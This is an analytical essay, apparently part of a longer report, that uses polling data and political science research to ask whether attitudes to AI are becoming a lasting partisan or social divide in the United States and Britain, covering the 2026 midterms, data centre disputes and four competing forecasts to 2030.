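### The August survey

The best evidence that data centres affected votes comes from a survey of 1,000 American adults in August 2026. The survey, reported in the TPM article, found that 65 per cent opposed building data centres in their communities, including 76 per cent of Democrats, 67 per cent of independents and 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked to explain their view, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry, so most of the opposition was probably more about the buildings and their effects than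 the technology.

Among opponents of data centres, 48 per cent planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25 per cent for the Republican. This gap alone means little, because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres. But opponents were still more likely to plan to vote Democratic after accounting for partisanship, ideology and demographic characteristics.

That is a better test than the exit poll, but people answered the survey only once, so it can't show which opinion came first. Some people may have turned to the Democrats because they disliked data centres. Others may have chosen the Democrats for different reasons and then adopted their candidates' view, especially once Trump had said that people who did not want a data centre could live in "squalor". A third factor could also have produced both opinions. For example, someone whose electricity bill had doubled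 might have blamed both the nearest data centre and the party in power. Controlling for partisanship does not remove this problem, because two self-described independents can feel very differently about Trump.

Following the same people from 2025 to the election would help to separate these explanations. So would comparing how much Republicans lost in districts with a disputed data centre and in similar districts without one.

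### AI and the Democratic wave

The Democrats already led by 11 points in July, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), and presidents' parties usually lose seats in midterms. AI could still have contributed to that lead, because opposition to data centres had risen from 42 to 63 per cent between December and July. The Republicans also lost in places with no prominent data centre dispute, which is better evidence that AI didn't decide the election.

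AI may have made a modest difference by giving Democrats a concrete example of things voters already disliked. The Democrats' House campaign committee wanted advertisements about Republicans' records on AI and data centres in nearly half the races it targeted. Democrats campaigned against data centres and won in Texas and Ohio, which are among the main places where companies are building them. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Husted and returned to the Senate, two years after the cryptocurrency industry helped defeat him in the race for the state's other seat. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" where it needed to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*).

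People who interpret the result often have a stake in it. Greg Casar, who sponsors the House bill to ban superintelligence, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Adam Kovacevich, who heads the industry-backed Chamber of Progress, replied that AI and data centres were low priorities for voters, like climate change. The Echelon poll supports Kovacevich on priorities, but a low-ranking issue can still matter when it affects what voters think of a party's allies and motives.

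Politicians will act on their own interpretations of the result before researchers can test them. Carson expects candidates from both parties to be critical of technology in 2028. Leading the Future ended the campaign with more than $20 million unspent and says it will be active again in that election. It may have less money than it expected, because in September Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million.

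## How voters divide over AI

The midterm exit polls recorded what Americans said about AI on one day, when many of them were mainly voting for or against Donald Trump. Surveys taken over several years better show whether opinions about AI follow party, and whether they also follow gender, age, education or occupation. In a cleavage, opinions follow both party and social group, and people feel that they belong to one side.

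### How the American parties swapped places

In June 2025, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. Republicans had previously been the more concerned party, and by 2026 Democrats were. The table gives the percentage of each party who were more concerned than excited each year, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

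| Year | Republicans | Democrats | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | 37 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | 38 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | 52 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | 51 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | 50 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | 52 |

Americans as a whole were no more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2023, but Republicans became ten points less concerned and Democrats ten points more. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. Moderates in both parties hardly moved. People with strong views tend to follow politicians closely, so this pattern fits the idea that voters were taking their lead from Trump and his opponents, though the survey can't prove it.

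Expectations about jobs changed in the same way. In 2024, 70 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years. In 2026, 68 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats thought so.

Hooghe and Marks's Party Cleavage Index is a group's share of a party's supporters minus its share of everyone. People who were more concerned than excited about AI made up 56 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of all adults in 2026, so the index is 4 points for the Democrats, and it is −3 for the Republicans. In Hooghe and Marks's example of workers and a socialist party, it was 20. They designed the index for social groups, and people who give the same answer to a pollster are not really a group, but the comparison shows that the parties still share this worry fairly evenly.

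Polls taken after the AI companies' warnings in September 2026 show larger gaps between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In an October poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, 63 per cent of Democrats and 47 per cent of Republicans said AI was bad for society. In the same poll, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). These questions differ from the one in the table, so the results can't show how much the gap grew after June.

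Republicans also disagree among themselves. In the October poll, 80 per cent of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49 per cent of other Republicans. That 31-point gap is nearly twice the gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is bad for society, although approval of Trump divides people more than most questions do.

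### Why people who share a worry trust different people

Most voters in both parties want more regulation. In a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, 65 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 per cent of Democrats, 72 per cent of independents and 53 per cent of Republicans (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*). By October, the figures in the ABC poll were 80 per cent for Democrats, 66 per cent for independents and 54 per cent for Republicans. About eight in ten Americans want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Republicans in that poll gave more weight to growth and competition with China, and Democrats to the environment.

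The parties disagree more about whether the government can be trusted to regulate AI, and their answers depend on who is president. In 2024, under Joe Biden, 70 per cent of Republicans and 54 per cent of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In February 2026, under Donald Trump, the figures were 61 per cent of Republicans and 74 per cent of Democrats (Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). A Democrat can therefore want the government to regulate AI but expect the Trump administration to do it badly, and a Republican could take the same view under a Democratic president. The division could reverse if a Democrat takes office in 2029, even if voters' views on AI stay the same.

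Opinions of AI companies now also divide by party. In 2024, 60 per cent of Republicans and 59 per cent of Democrats lacked confidence that American companies would develop AI responsibly. By 2026 the share had fallen to 53 per cent among Republicans and risen to 65 per cent among Democrats. The Washington Times (2026) reported a similar split in the Axios Harris ranking of company reputations. Trump's closeness to the companies probably explains part of the split.

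Some of the difference seems older than Trump's presidency, since American conservatives have long been wary of international institutions. In March 2025, 54 per cent of Democrats but only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union to regulate AI, and Democrats trusted the EU more than their own country. Conservatives' wariness would matter if a president asked Congress to approve a treaty on superintelligence.

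Annenberg also asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost to Trump in 2024, would have done a better job than he has in each of eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans thought so. The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with about 75 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. It is still large, but a question that names Trump and Harris would probably divide Americans on almost any subject.

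Neither party has a consistent lead among voters on AI. In September 2026, a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead on who would handle AI better (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. In the October ABC poll, 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 19 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 49 per cent trusted neither. Many voters in the exit polls a few weeks later also said they trusted neither.

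### Gender, age and income

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults in February what effect AI would have on society over the next twenty years. The last column is the percentage who expected a positive effect minus the percentage who expected a negative one.

| Group | Use chatbots (%) | Positive (%) | Negative (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
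| Men | 50 | 22 | 36 | −14 |
| Women | 47 | 11 | 43 | −32 |
| Aged 18–29 | 66 | 14 | 48 | −34 |
| Aged 65 and over | 23 | 15 | 35 | −20 |
| Lower income | 41 | 14 | 40 | −26 |
| Upper income | 66 | 23 | 33 | −10 |
| Republicans | 49 | 19 | 37 | −18 |
| Democrats | 50 | 14 | 43 | −29 |

The parties were 11 points apart, a smaller gap than those between men and women (18 points), the top and bottom income groups (16), and the youngest and oldest (14). Asian Americans were the only racial group that expected more good than harm from AI.

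Some of these differences reinforce the party gap. American women and young people are more negative about AI than men and older people, and they also vote Democratic more often. The age differences have moved closer to the party pattern over time. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose from 42 to 55 per cent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64 (Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb*).

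Education explains the party gap less well. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 27 per cent of voters surveyed were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, compared with only about a fifth of graduates. Yet Annenberg found that 50 per cent of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32 per cent of employed Republicans, even though American graduates lean Democratic. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but party seems to affect how people see the threat more than their own qualifications do.

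Heavy use of AI does not necessarily make people like it. Young Americans use chatbots the most and are the most pessimistic about AI. In Britain, members of Generation Z (roughly, people in their teens and twenties) are more likely than older people both to use AI regularly and to limit their use of it, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026). But British people who have used AI tools are nearly three times as likely to feel excited about AI as those who have not, perhaps because curious people are more likely to try it.

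The gender gap is the most consistent of these differences. In an April 2026 survey of 2,000 people in Britain, 33 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women agreed that AI was positive for the country (King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026)). Among students, the figures were higher and the gap was wider, at 58 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women. However, gender is a poor basis for a lasting divide between parties. Men and women share homes, so they do not form separate communities that a party could organise, unlike industrial workers.

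The polls provide even less evidence about identity. Crulli and Emanuele asked people whether they identified with others who took their side in a conflict, but none of these polls asked an equivalent question about AI. The King's College researchers found that many people hold both favourable and unfavourable opinions of AI rather than falling into "pro" and "anti" camps. Forty-two per cent of British adults deliberately limit how much AI they use, and refusing it could become part of people's identity, as not eating meat has for some. So far, the most common reason for limiting AI use is concern about data privacy and security, which people can have without identifying with a group.

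### Green and Reform voters in Britain

In Britain, the Greens and Reform UK have both gained voters who worry about AI, though the parties disagree on most other issues. *What the UK public thinks about AI*, from the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, draws on a December 2025 survey of 2,774 adults. Since the 2024 election, support in the sample had risen from 13 to 23 per cent for Reform and from 6 to 16 per cent for the Greens, mostly by taking voters from Labour. People who had left Labour were more worried about AI than those who had stayed.

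The report argues that trust in government determines which way these voters go. People who think the state could still control AI move to the Greens, and people who have given up on the state move to Reform. The report divides the public into six types by their attitudes to AI. Among "Pragmatic Sceptics", 82 per cent used AI, 81 per cent were worried, and 40 per cent were switching to the Greens. Only 31 per cent of "Disengaged Traditionalists" had ever tried AI, and this group was moving to Reform.

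The regional figures don't support the argument well. In the East Midlands, 64 per cent of people had no trust at all in the government to control AI, and Reform had gained 11 points, while in Scotland the figures were 51 per cent and 21 points. The cause could also run the other way, because people who vote Reform tend to distrust institutions in general. More in Common's *Britons’ attitudes towards technology* found that Reform supporters trusted every institution that might introduce new technology less than other voters did, with the widest gaps for the media regulator Ofcom, universities and the EU. Someone who left Labour over the cost of living might be gloomier about many things, including AI. The survey also predates Andy Burnham's arrival as prime minister, which may have changed how former Labour voters see the government.

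More in Common found a similar overlap between left and right. It sorts the British public into seven groups, one of which, the "Progressive Activists", is nearly as likely to vote Green as Labour. They are confident with technology, but their trust in how government and big business use it is as low as that of three groups that lean towards Reform. Labour voters are more trusting and are the heaviest users of AI assistants, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. The pattern resembles the one for European integration, with support in the centre and distrust at both ends.

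The December survey bears on whether one campaign could win over both ends, because it asked people to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth.

| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires (%) | Support business (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90 | 6 |
| Labour | 62 | 31 |
| Reform | 55 | 34 |
| Conservative | 47 | 49 |

The report recommends this message to campaigners for AI regulation because it appeals to both Green and Reform voters. But neither option mentioned AI, so the answers mainly show that many British people dislike billionaires. The agreement may also break down when a particular billionaire is named. For example, 44 per cent of Reform voters approved of Elon Musk, compared with 3 per cent of Green voters.

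### Work, automation and the radical right

Earlier automation affected how people voted. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voters in 13 West European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated which jobs each person would probably have had, given their age, sex, education and region. They then combined this with how easily robots could do those jobs and how fast the country was buying robots. Because they used likely rather than actual jobs, people who had already lost factory work still counted as exposed. More exposed people were more likely to vote for the radical right and less satisfied with their government. Carl Benedikt Frey and colleagues found that Trump did better in 2016 in parts of the United States with more robots.

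Thomas Kurer's research suggests that workers who kept routine jobs but felt their social standing slipping were also an important source of support for right-wing populists.

AI affects different jobs. A widely used index by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues goes through the tasks in an occupation and asks whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes. Let D be the share of tasks for which the model alone could do this, and T the share for which it would need extra software. One version of the index is

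exposure = D + 0.5 × T

If an occupation has 20 tasks, and a model could speed up eight by itself and six with extra software, the occupation's exposure is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.55. Exposure is high in writing, programming and analysis, and tends to be higher in well-paid jobs. The index doesn't show whether a faster worker will earn more or lose the job.

Many exposed workers are therefore graduates, who in Western Europe tend to support green and liberal parties. Yet the research on 26 European countries mentioned earlier found that exposure to AI, like exposure to robots, was associated with support for the radical right. If graduates turn to the radical right as factory workers did, AI could weaken the education divide that separates green from nationalist voters. If they stay with their parties and ask for protection, the divide will remain, and left-wing parties will have a new group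 of anxious supporters.

Most people don't yet see AI as a threat to professionals in particular. In the December 2025 survey in Britain, the loss of high-paying jobs ranked low among the dangers people expected or feared. But King's College London found that 69 per cent of the public, 69 per cent of workers, 68 per cent of students and 63 per cent of employers worried about the economic effect of job losses. Because employers worry nearly as much as workers, this concern does little to divide the groups.

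People who agree that AI will eliminate jobs may still want different remedies. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues surveyed 6,056 Americans and Canadians for *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, asking who would win and lose from AI, including whether it would help workers or replace them. Using latent class analysis, which groups people by similar patterns of answers, they found four groups (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who saw AI as a threat wanted policies to delay job losses, while more optimistic people preferred to help workers adapt, through measures such as retraining. These beliefs already followed party lines, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit them.

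Caltech dates the survey to November 2023, when Republicans were still the more worried party in Pew's figures. The party divisions it found may have changed since. A statistical method produced the four groups, and their members do not know they belong to one. Politicians may also misjudge these groups, since *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* found that 1,100 local politicians in Canada had systematically different beliefs about AI's economic effects from 5,510 of their constituents.

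### Whether politicians can mobilise people over AI

Battiston and colleagues tested what happens when a politician takes up the subject. They registered their plan in advance and ran the experiment between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Of the 11,418 people they surveyed, 3,304 read nothing, and the rest read one of three short statements by an invented politician:

- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote automation and AI.
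- The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene, and whether they would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The table shows the effect of each statement, in percentage points, compared with reading nothing.

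| Outcome | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Gives job losses as a reason | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant effect |

The statements changed what people wanted but did not make them more willing to act. Among people shown no statement, 45 per cent were willing to sign a petition. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced this by about 3 points, and the pessimistic statement, which increased demand for intervention the most, did not raise willingness to sign. Only about 3 per cent of the whole sample went on to sign a petition on the website, and just over half of them chose the balanced one.

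The fall in willingness to sign came from people who had no clear opinion beforehand. Reading a statement probably left some of them unsure which petition to support. People with an opinion tended to move towards the other side. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention among pessimists, and the other two made optimists more worried about jobs. Attention to AI therefore brought opinions closer together, whereas politicisation is expected to divide them. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties avoided the subject, since a populist gains little from raising an issue on which most people end up in the middle.

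Two years later, many people were ready to act, as the local votes against American data centres showed. This does not contradict the experiment, because its statements were about jobs and the economy, whereas a ballot on a data centre concerns a particular building and perhaps a higher electricity bill. The invented politician also had no party, so respondents could not take sides out of party loyalty. By 2026 voters could, because Trump was championing AI and prominent Democrats were attacking it.

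The share of American adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28 per cent in August 2024 to 44 per cent in February 2026, according to Gottfried and colleagues. If people without a clear opinion caused the fall in the experiment, there are probably fewer of them now. The statements in the experiment also pushed opinions further apart among people over 65 and those whose jobs were highly exposed to AI. As more people feel exposed, the same statements might divide them more.

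When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the respondents again about two months later, the statements no longer had any effect on their policy preferences. Some of the worry recorded in the September and October 2026 polls may fade in the same way, since those polls followed weeks of alarming news.

Toscano and Stone ran a different experiment in January 2026, with nearly 6,200 Americans. They showed each person a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump voters and Harris voters favoured candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump had done best, voters of both parties said they were less likely to vote for Republicans who wanted to override state AI laws. Elsewhere, that position did not clearly reduce support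 for Republicans.

People are poor judges of what would change their vote, and Toscano campaigns against overriding state laws. But each person was shown a position at random, so the comparison between positions is fair even if the size of the effects is not reliable. A Republican in one of those 17 states is unlikely to lose to a Democrat in November, so voters there who dislike the party's position on AI can hurt the candidate most in a primary.

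## Arguments for and against AI becoming a lasting divide

Voters in both American parties worry about AI, and they disagree most about whom to trust with it. Observers make four different forecasts from facts like these. Parties may absorb AI into the existing argument between left and right. The large parties may stay internally split over it, with populists on both sides opposing their own leaders. A new divide may open between people who gain from AI and people who lose. The issue may also fade once every party promises safety.

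### Absorption into left against right

The argument for absorption has three premises:

1. Parties describe a new technology in the terms they already use.
2. AI touches so many areas of policy that few people hold a single opinion about it.
3. Voters who are unsure take their opinion from the party they already support.

If all three are true, being for or against AI will in time become part of being on the right or the left.

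The parliamentary speeches that Chueri and Törnberg studied support the first premise. Chueri and Törnberg propose the name "enablement–regulation axis" for the argument over whether governments should speed up AI adoption or set conditions on it, and party families line up on it roughly from right (enablement) to left (regulation). Dolan, who reports on a survey of Americans and Canadians by Borwein and colleagues, also expects existing debates to absorb AI. Party may now be affecting what people fear. According to *The Politics of AI*, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in how they saw the risk of losing work to AI until the end of 2025, but by early 2026 they were 4.2 percentage points apart.

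The economist Arnold Kling gives the most specific version of this forecast in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*. He argues that AI matters mainly to the college-educated core of the Democratic Party, because a degree is worth less if AI can do a graduate's work. In his view, their hostility to AI joins a bundle of causes he calls the "Omnicause", which includes opposition to Trump, to the immigration agency ICE and to Israel. He predicts that the 2028 Democratic convention will boo anyone who speaks up for AI, while Republicans will listen to either side without much feeling. He wrote this months before the midterms, and the local votes against data centres suggest that he underestimated how strongly some Republicans feel.

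The main objection is that the left is not hostile to AI everywhere. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* reports a survey by the pollster Mandate of nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. Majorities of up to 57 per cent of progressive voters in the United States and Britain saw AI as harmful, while most similar voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain gave positive or neutral answers.

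Supporters of the absorption view can reply that parties usually settle their positions before their voters do. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41 and 45 per cent of people gave a neutral answer or did not know, so parties still have many people to persuade. This reply is fair for Europe, but it doesn't explain why American Republicans were more worried than Democrats in 2023 and less worried in 2026. The American evidence fits absorption into party loyalty better than absorption into left-wing or right-wing ideas.

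### A lasting split inside the large parties

The security expert Bruce Schneier has changed his forecast. In October 2025, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Could Drive 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025), he and Nathan Sanders thought the American parties were following their historical positions on technology, with Republicans doubting regulation and Democrats resisting corporate power. Five months later, in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, he instead described the argument as populism against institutions.

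The political scientist Kyle Saunders (2026) argues in *AIPolitics 18* that the main line between the American parties was economic in 1960 and has since shifted to separate educated cosmopolitans from populists. AI now divides people on both sides of that line. For example, Reid Hoffman, a technology investor and Democratic donor, was on the same side as Bernie Sanders in the 2024 election, but they are far apart on AI.

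Saunders narrowed his claim in *AIPolitics 19* in response to Kling's objection. He agrees that voters are fitting AI into their existing sets of opinions and says that his headline overstated the case, but he still thinks the split is real among donors, party staff and policy experts.

A split over AI within each party can last only if neither wing can get rid of the other, electoral rules leave critics with no better party to join, and new decisions keep reviving the dispute. The United States meets these conditions, and Britain largely does. Congress, for example, keeps facing bills on preemption, data centre permits and chip export limits. The forecast of a lasting split applies mainly to countries where small parties struggle, because critics elsewhere could found their own party.

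One faction could also win, ending the split within its party. A commentator quoted by GZERO Media suggested watching whether a politician who campaigns on AI comes to dominate either party, as Trump did on trade. Defeated factions tend to fall silent or change parties, and the issue then divides one party from the other, as civil rights did in the United States. But this can take a long time, as it did in the British Conservatives' quarrel over Europe.

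Saunders describes two ways the split could spread to voters. The first is unemployment, which the political scientist Andy Hall expects to cause a populist backlash if it rises by about two percentage points and people clearly see AI as the reason. Saunders doubts the reason would be clear, since in a recession people would also blame interest rates and tariffs. The second is the cost of data centres, where a backlash has begun. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half their city council over a data centre.

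He thinks the two grievances differ in kind, because politicians can bargain over an electricity bill but can't offer much to somebody who feels that a machine has devalued their degree. He admits that the polls he uses don't fit this argument well, since they show that older white Democrats are the most hostile to AI, although younger graduates have more to lose. He says he will have been wrong if unemployment or data centres provoke a backlash and voters still don't sort themselves by their views on AI within an election or two. In that case, he writes, the split was only "a donor-class spat I oversold with a good headline".

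Donations from technology companies may not stop a populist from taking up AI as an issue. *AI Populism is Coming* argues that a politician could attack these companies while accepting their money, because voters have forgiven Trump and Nigel Farage similar contradictions. In Britain, the issue may be most awkward for Labour. *UK Compass* found that the public divides by only seven points on whether the health service should share patient data with technology companies. People who still vote Labour tend to favour sharing, while those who have left the party tend to oppose it more intensely.

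### A new cleavage between winners and losers

In October 2026, the site run by Sam and Lawrence Freedman published a guest post by the polling firm Focaldata under the headline *AI as the next political divide*. Scholars are more cautious. According to Hooghe and Marks, a shock to society produces a lasting divide, or cleavage, if it permanently changes the life chances of particular groups, if their members can hardly escape the effects, and if parties form with those groups as their core.

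They argue that the information revolution, which began in the 1960s, caused all this and made education the dividing line. They compared how much green and nationalist parties over-represent people with higher education in eight Western European countries. On their Party Cleavage Index, the gap between green and nationalist parties grew from 10.1 points in 1975 to 41.0 in 2020.

AI could do something similar if it permanently lowered the value of certain skills and the people who had them could not retrain. Hayward suspects that the losers will be graduates. He thinks becoming obsolete would radicalise them more than becoming poor, because they expected their degrees to secure their place in society. He also cites research from Tufts University suggesting that job losses would fall mostly on cities such as New York, San Francisco and Boston, which would make the losers easier to recognise.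 Magistro, Borwein and colleagues ask in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* whether AI will provoke a backlash as globalisation did, since both promise jobs and lower prices but also displace workers.

So far, people who share a view of AI have little else in common. In a YouGov poll reported in TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, opinions of AI companies varied more with people's use of AI than with party or gender. Among daily users, 41 per cent had a favourable view and 34 per cent an unfavourable one, while 76 per cent of non-users had an unfavourable view. AI use may be a less lasting basis for a divide than education, because non-users can start using AI at any time, whereas few people go to university in middle age.

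The supporters of AI are just as mixed. City Journal's *Building Public Support for Artificial Intelligence* uses a study by Echelon Insights that sorts American voters into seven "tribes". Young, mostly male enthusiasts make up 13 per cent of voters, and largely Republican optimists make up 17 per cent. Another 12 per cent are suburban graduates who like technology but are slightly cool on AI. City Journal hopes to unite these groups, which total 42 per cent of voters, because they agree about AI "while disagreeing about almost everything else". Agreement on AI alone might be enough to pass a law, but it is a poor basis for a party.

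Job losses can also weaken the group that suffers them. In 1957, workers were 47.4 per cent of West German voters, and the Social Democrats over-represented them by 27.4 points. By 2020, workers were 14.7 per cent of voters, and the over-representation had fallen to 1.9 points. Translators who lose their work to AI and scatter into other jobs will have less in common than they had as translators. People who keep their jobs but lose pay or status may be easier to organise. If AI reduced many kinds of office work at once, retraining would offer little escape.

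Chueri and Törnberg expect that visible job losses could strengthen demands for compensation. But if the people who lose out kept voting as they do now and only added AI to their complaints, existing party divides would absorb the issue. A new divide would also take time to form. Green parties emerged about two decades after the information revolution began, so we could expect only the first signs of an AI divide by 2030.

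### Fading into agreement

Any divide between parties over AI may fade because most people want the same things from it, such as safety and secure jobs. If parties find that the same promises are popular with everyone, AI will become a valence issue. Officials can then settle the details out of public view, as they did with genetically modified food.

Battiston and colleagues give this forecast its best scholarly support. In their survey of three countries, 66 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and the political statements tested mostly brought opinions closer together. They conclude that technologies with very uncertain effects may not polarise voters as earlier economic shocks did. In the commentary *Beyond the AI Backlash*, Nwanevu calls AI the one significant issue on which Americans agree. In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet*,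 Mihm (2026) warns that this consensus could bring a new kind of groupthink.

AI's salience does not seem to be falling, however. GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide* (2026) reports a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration. But an issue can matter a great deal without dividing parties. *Artificial Debates* notes that by 2022, 64 per cent of Americans thought social media had been bad for democracy, yet no new party emerged as a result.

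A bigger problem for the forecast that the divide will fade is that promising safety is easy until a law stops somebody from building something. New models also come out every few months and raise new questions for politicians. The divide is therefore most likely to fade over harms that nobody defends and least likely to fade over data centres.

### Whether a shared danger can have a constituency

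Catastrophic risk poses a special difficulty for campaigners, because a danger to everyone gives no group a particular reason to organise against it.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a story needs a victim to rescue if it is to move people to act, and that extinction leaves nobody to rescue. The post cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) adds that people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection between warnings of extinction and their own lives.

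*AI risk and the rational voter* makes the economic argument that voters gain little from studying even a danger that threatens everybody, because one vote almost never decides an election. But this applies equally to pensions and wars, which do divide parties, so it cannot by itself explain why AI would not divide them. People do not need to study such subjects if a union, church or party tells them which side is theirs. AI safety lacks organisations that can do this for millions of people.

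A shared danger can still have a constituency if concern about it is part of a wider set of beliefs. A nuclear war would have killed supporters of every party, yet the West German Greens could campaign against American missiles because the cause fitted the rest of their voters' outlook.

Campaigners against superintelligence could try the same approach. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that protests against future superintelligence can attract only a limited number of people without a broader coalition. Combining the causes may do them little harm. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, in which reading about extinction made participants more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about immediate harms.

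Leaders may also act on AI without pressure from voters. A reader commenting on *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI* argues that a president who feared for his own family would act against AI whatever voters thought. This is plausible, but the governments that took up catastrophic AI risk in 2023 dropped it within two years.

### What to look for by 2030

By the end of 2030, the United States will have held a presidential election and another midterm, and Britain, Germany and the EU should each have held a parliamentary election.

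| Forecast | What we would see by 2030 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Parties' views on AI match their economic views in most countries, and Democrats stay more critical whoever is president | The American parties swap places again |
| Split inside parties | AI decides primaries in both American parties, and many legislators defy their leaders on AI bills | One wing takes over its party and the other gives up |
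| New cleavage | People in exposed occupations favour the same party at two elections in a row and see themselves as a group | They vote like other people with the same education |
| Fading | Parties make similar promises, and AI laws pass by large majorities | Legislators keep dividing along the same lines over AI laws |

Hooghe and Marks's index can show how strong a new cleavage would have to be. Suppose that people in highly exposed occupations are 25 per cent of voters, and a party wins 10 per cent of the whole vote. If it wins 15 per cent among exposed workers, they make up 0.25 × 0.15 / 0.10, or 37.5 per cent, of its voters. The index is then 12.5 points, the difference between that share and their 25 per cent share of all voters. To match the 20.5 points by which green parties over-represented people with higher education in 2020, the party would need to win about 18 per cent of exposed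 workers. A party could therefore have a strong social base while most exposed workers voted for other parties.

Better opinion surveys are planned. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans' Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a project by Beatrice Magistro, who expects beliefs about AI's economic effects to shape electoral coalitions. She plans to survey 2,000 Americans in each of four rounds over 18 months. With samples of that size, a four-point difference between the parties in any one round could easily be due to chance, so the project will be better at detecting large changes than small ones.

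The most informative test of whether the divide will last may come in January 2029, if a Democrat becomes president. Democrats who worry about AI because they see it as a threat to workers should still worry under a president of their own party. If their worry falls and Republicans' worry rises, much of the present gap came from opposition to Trump.
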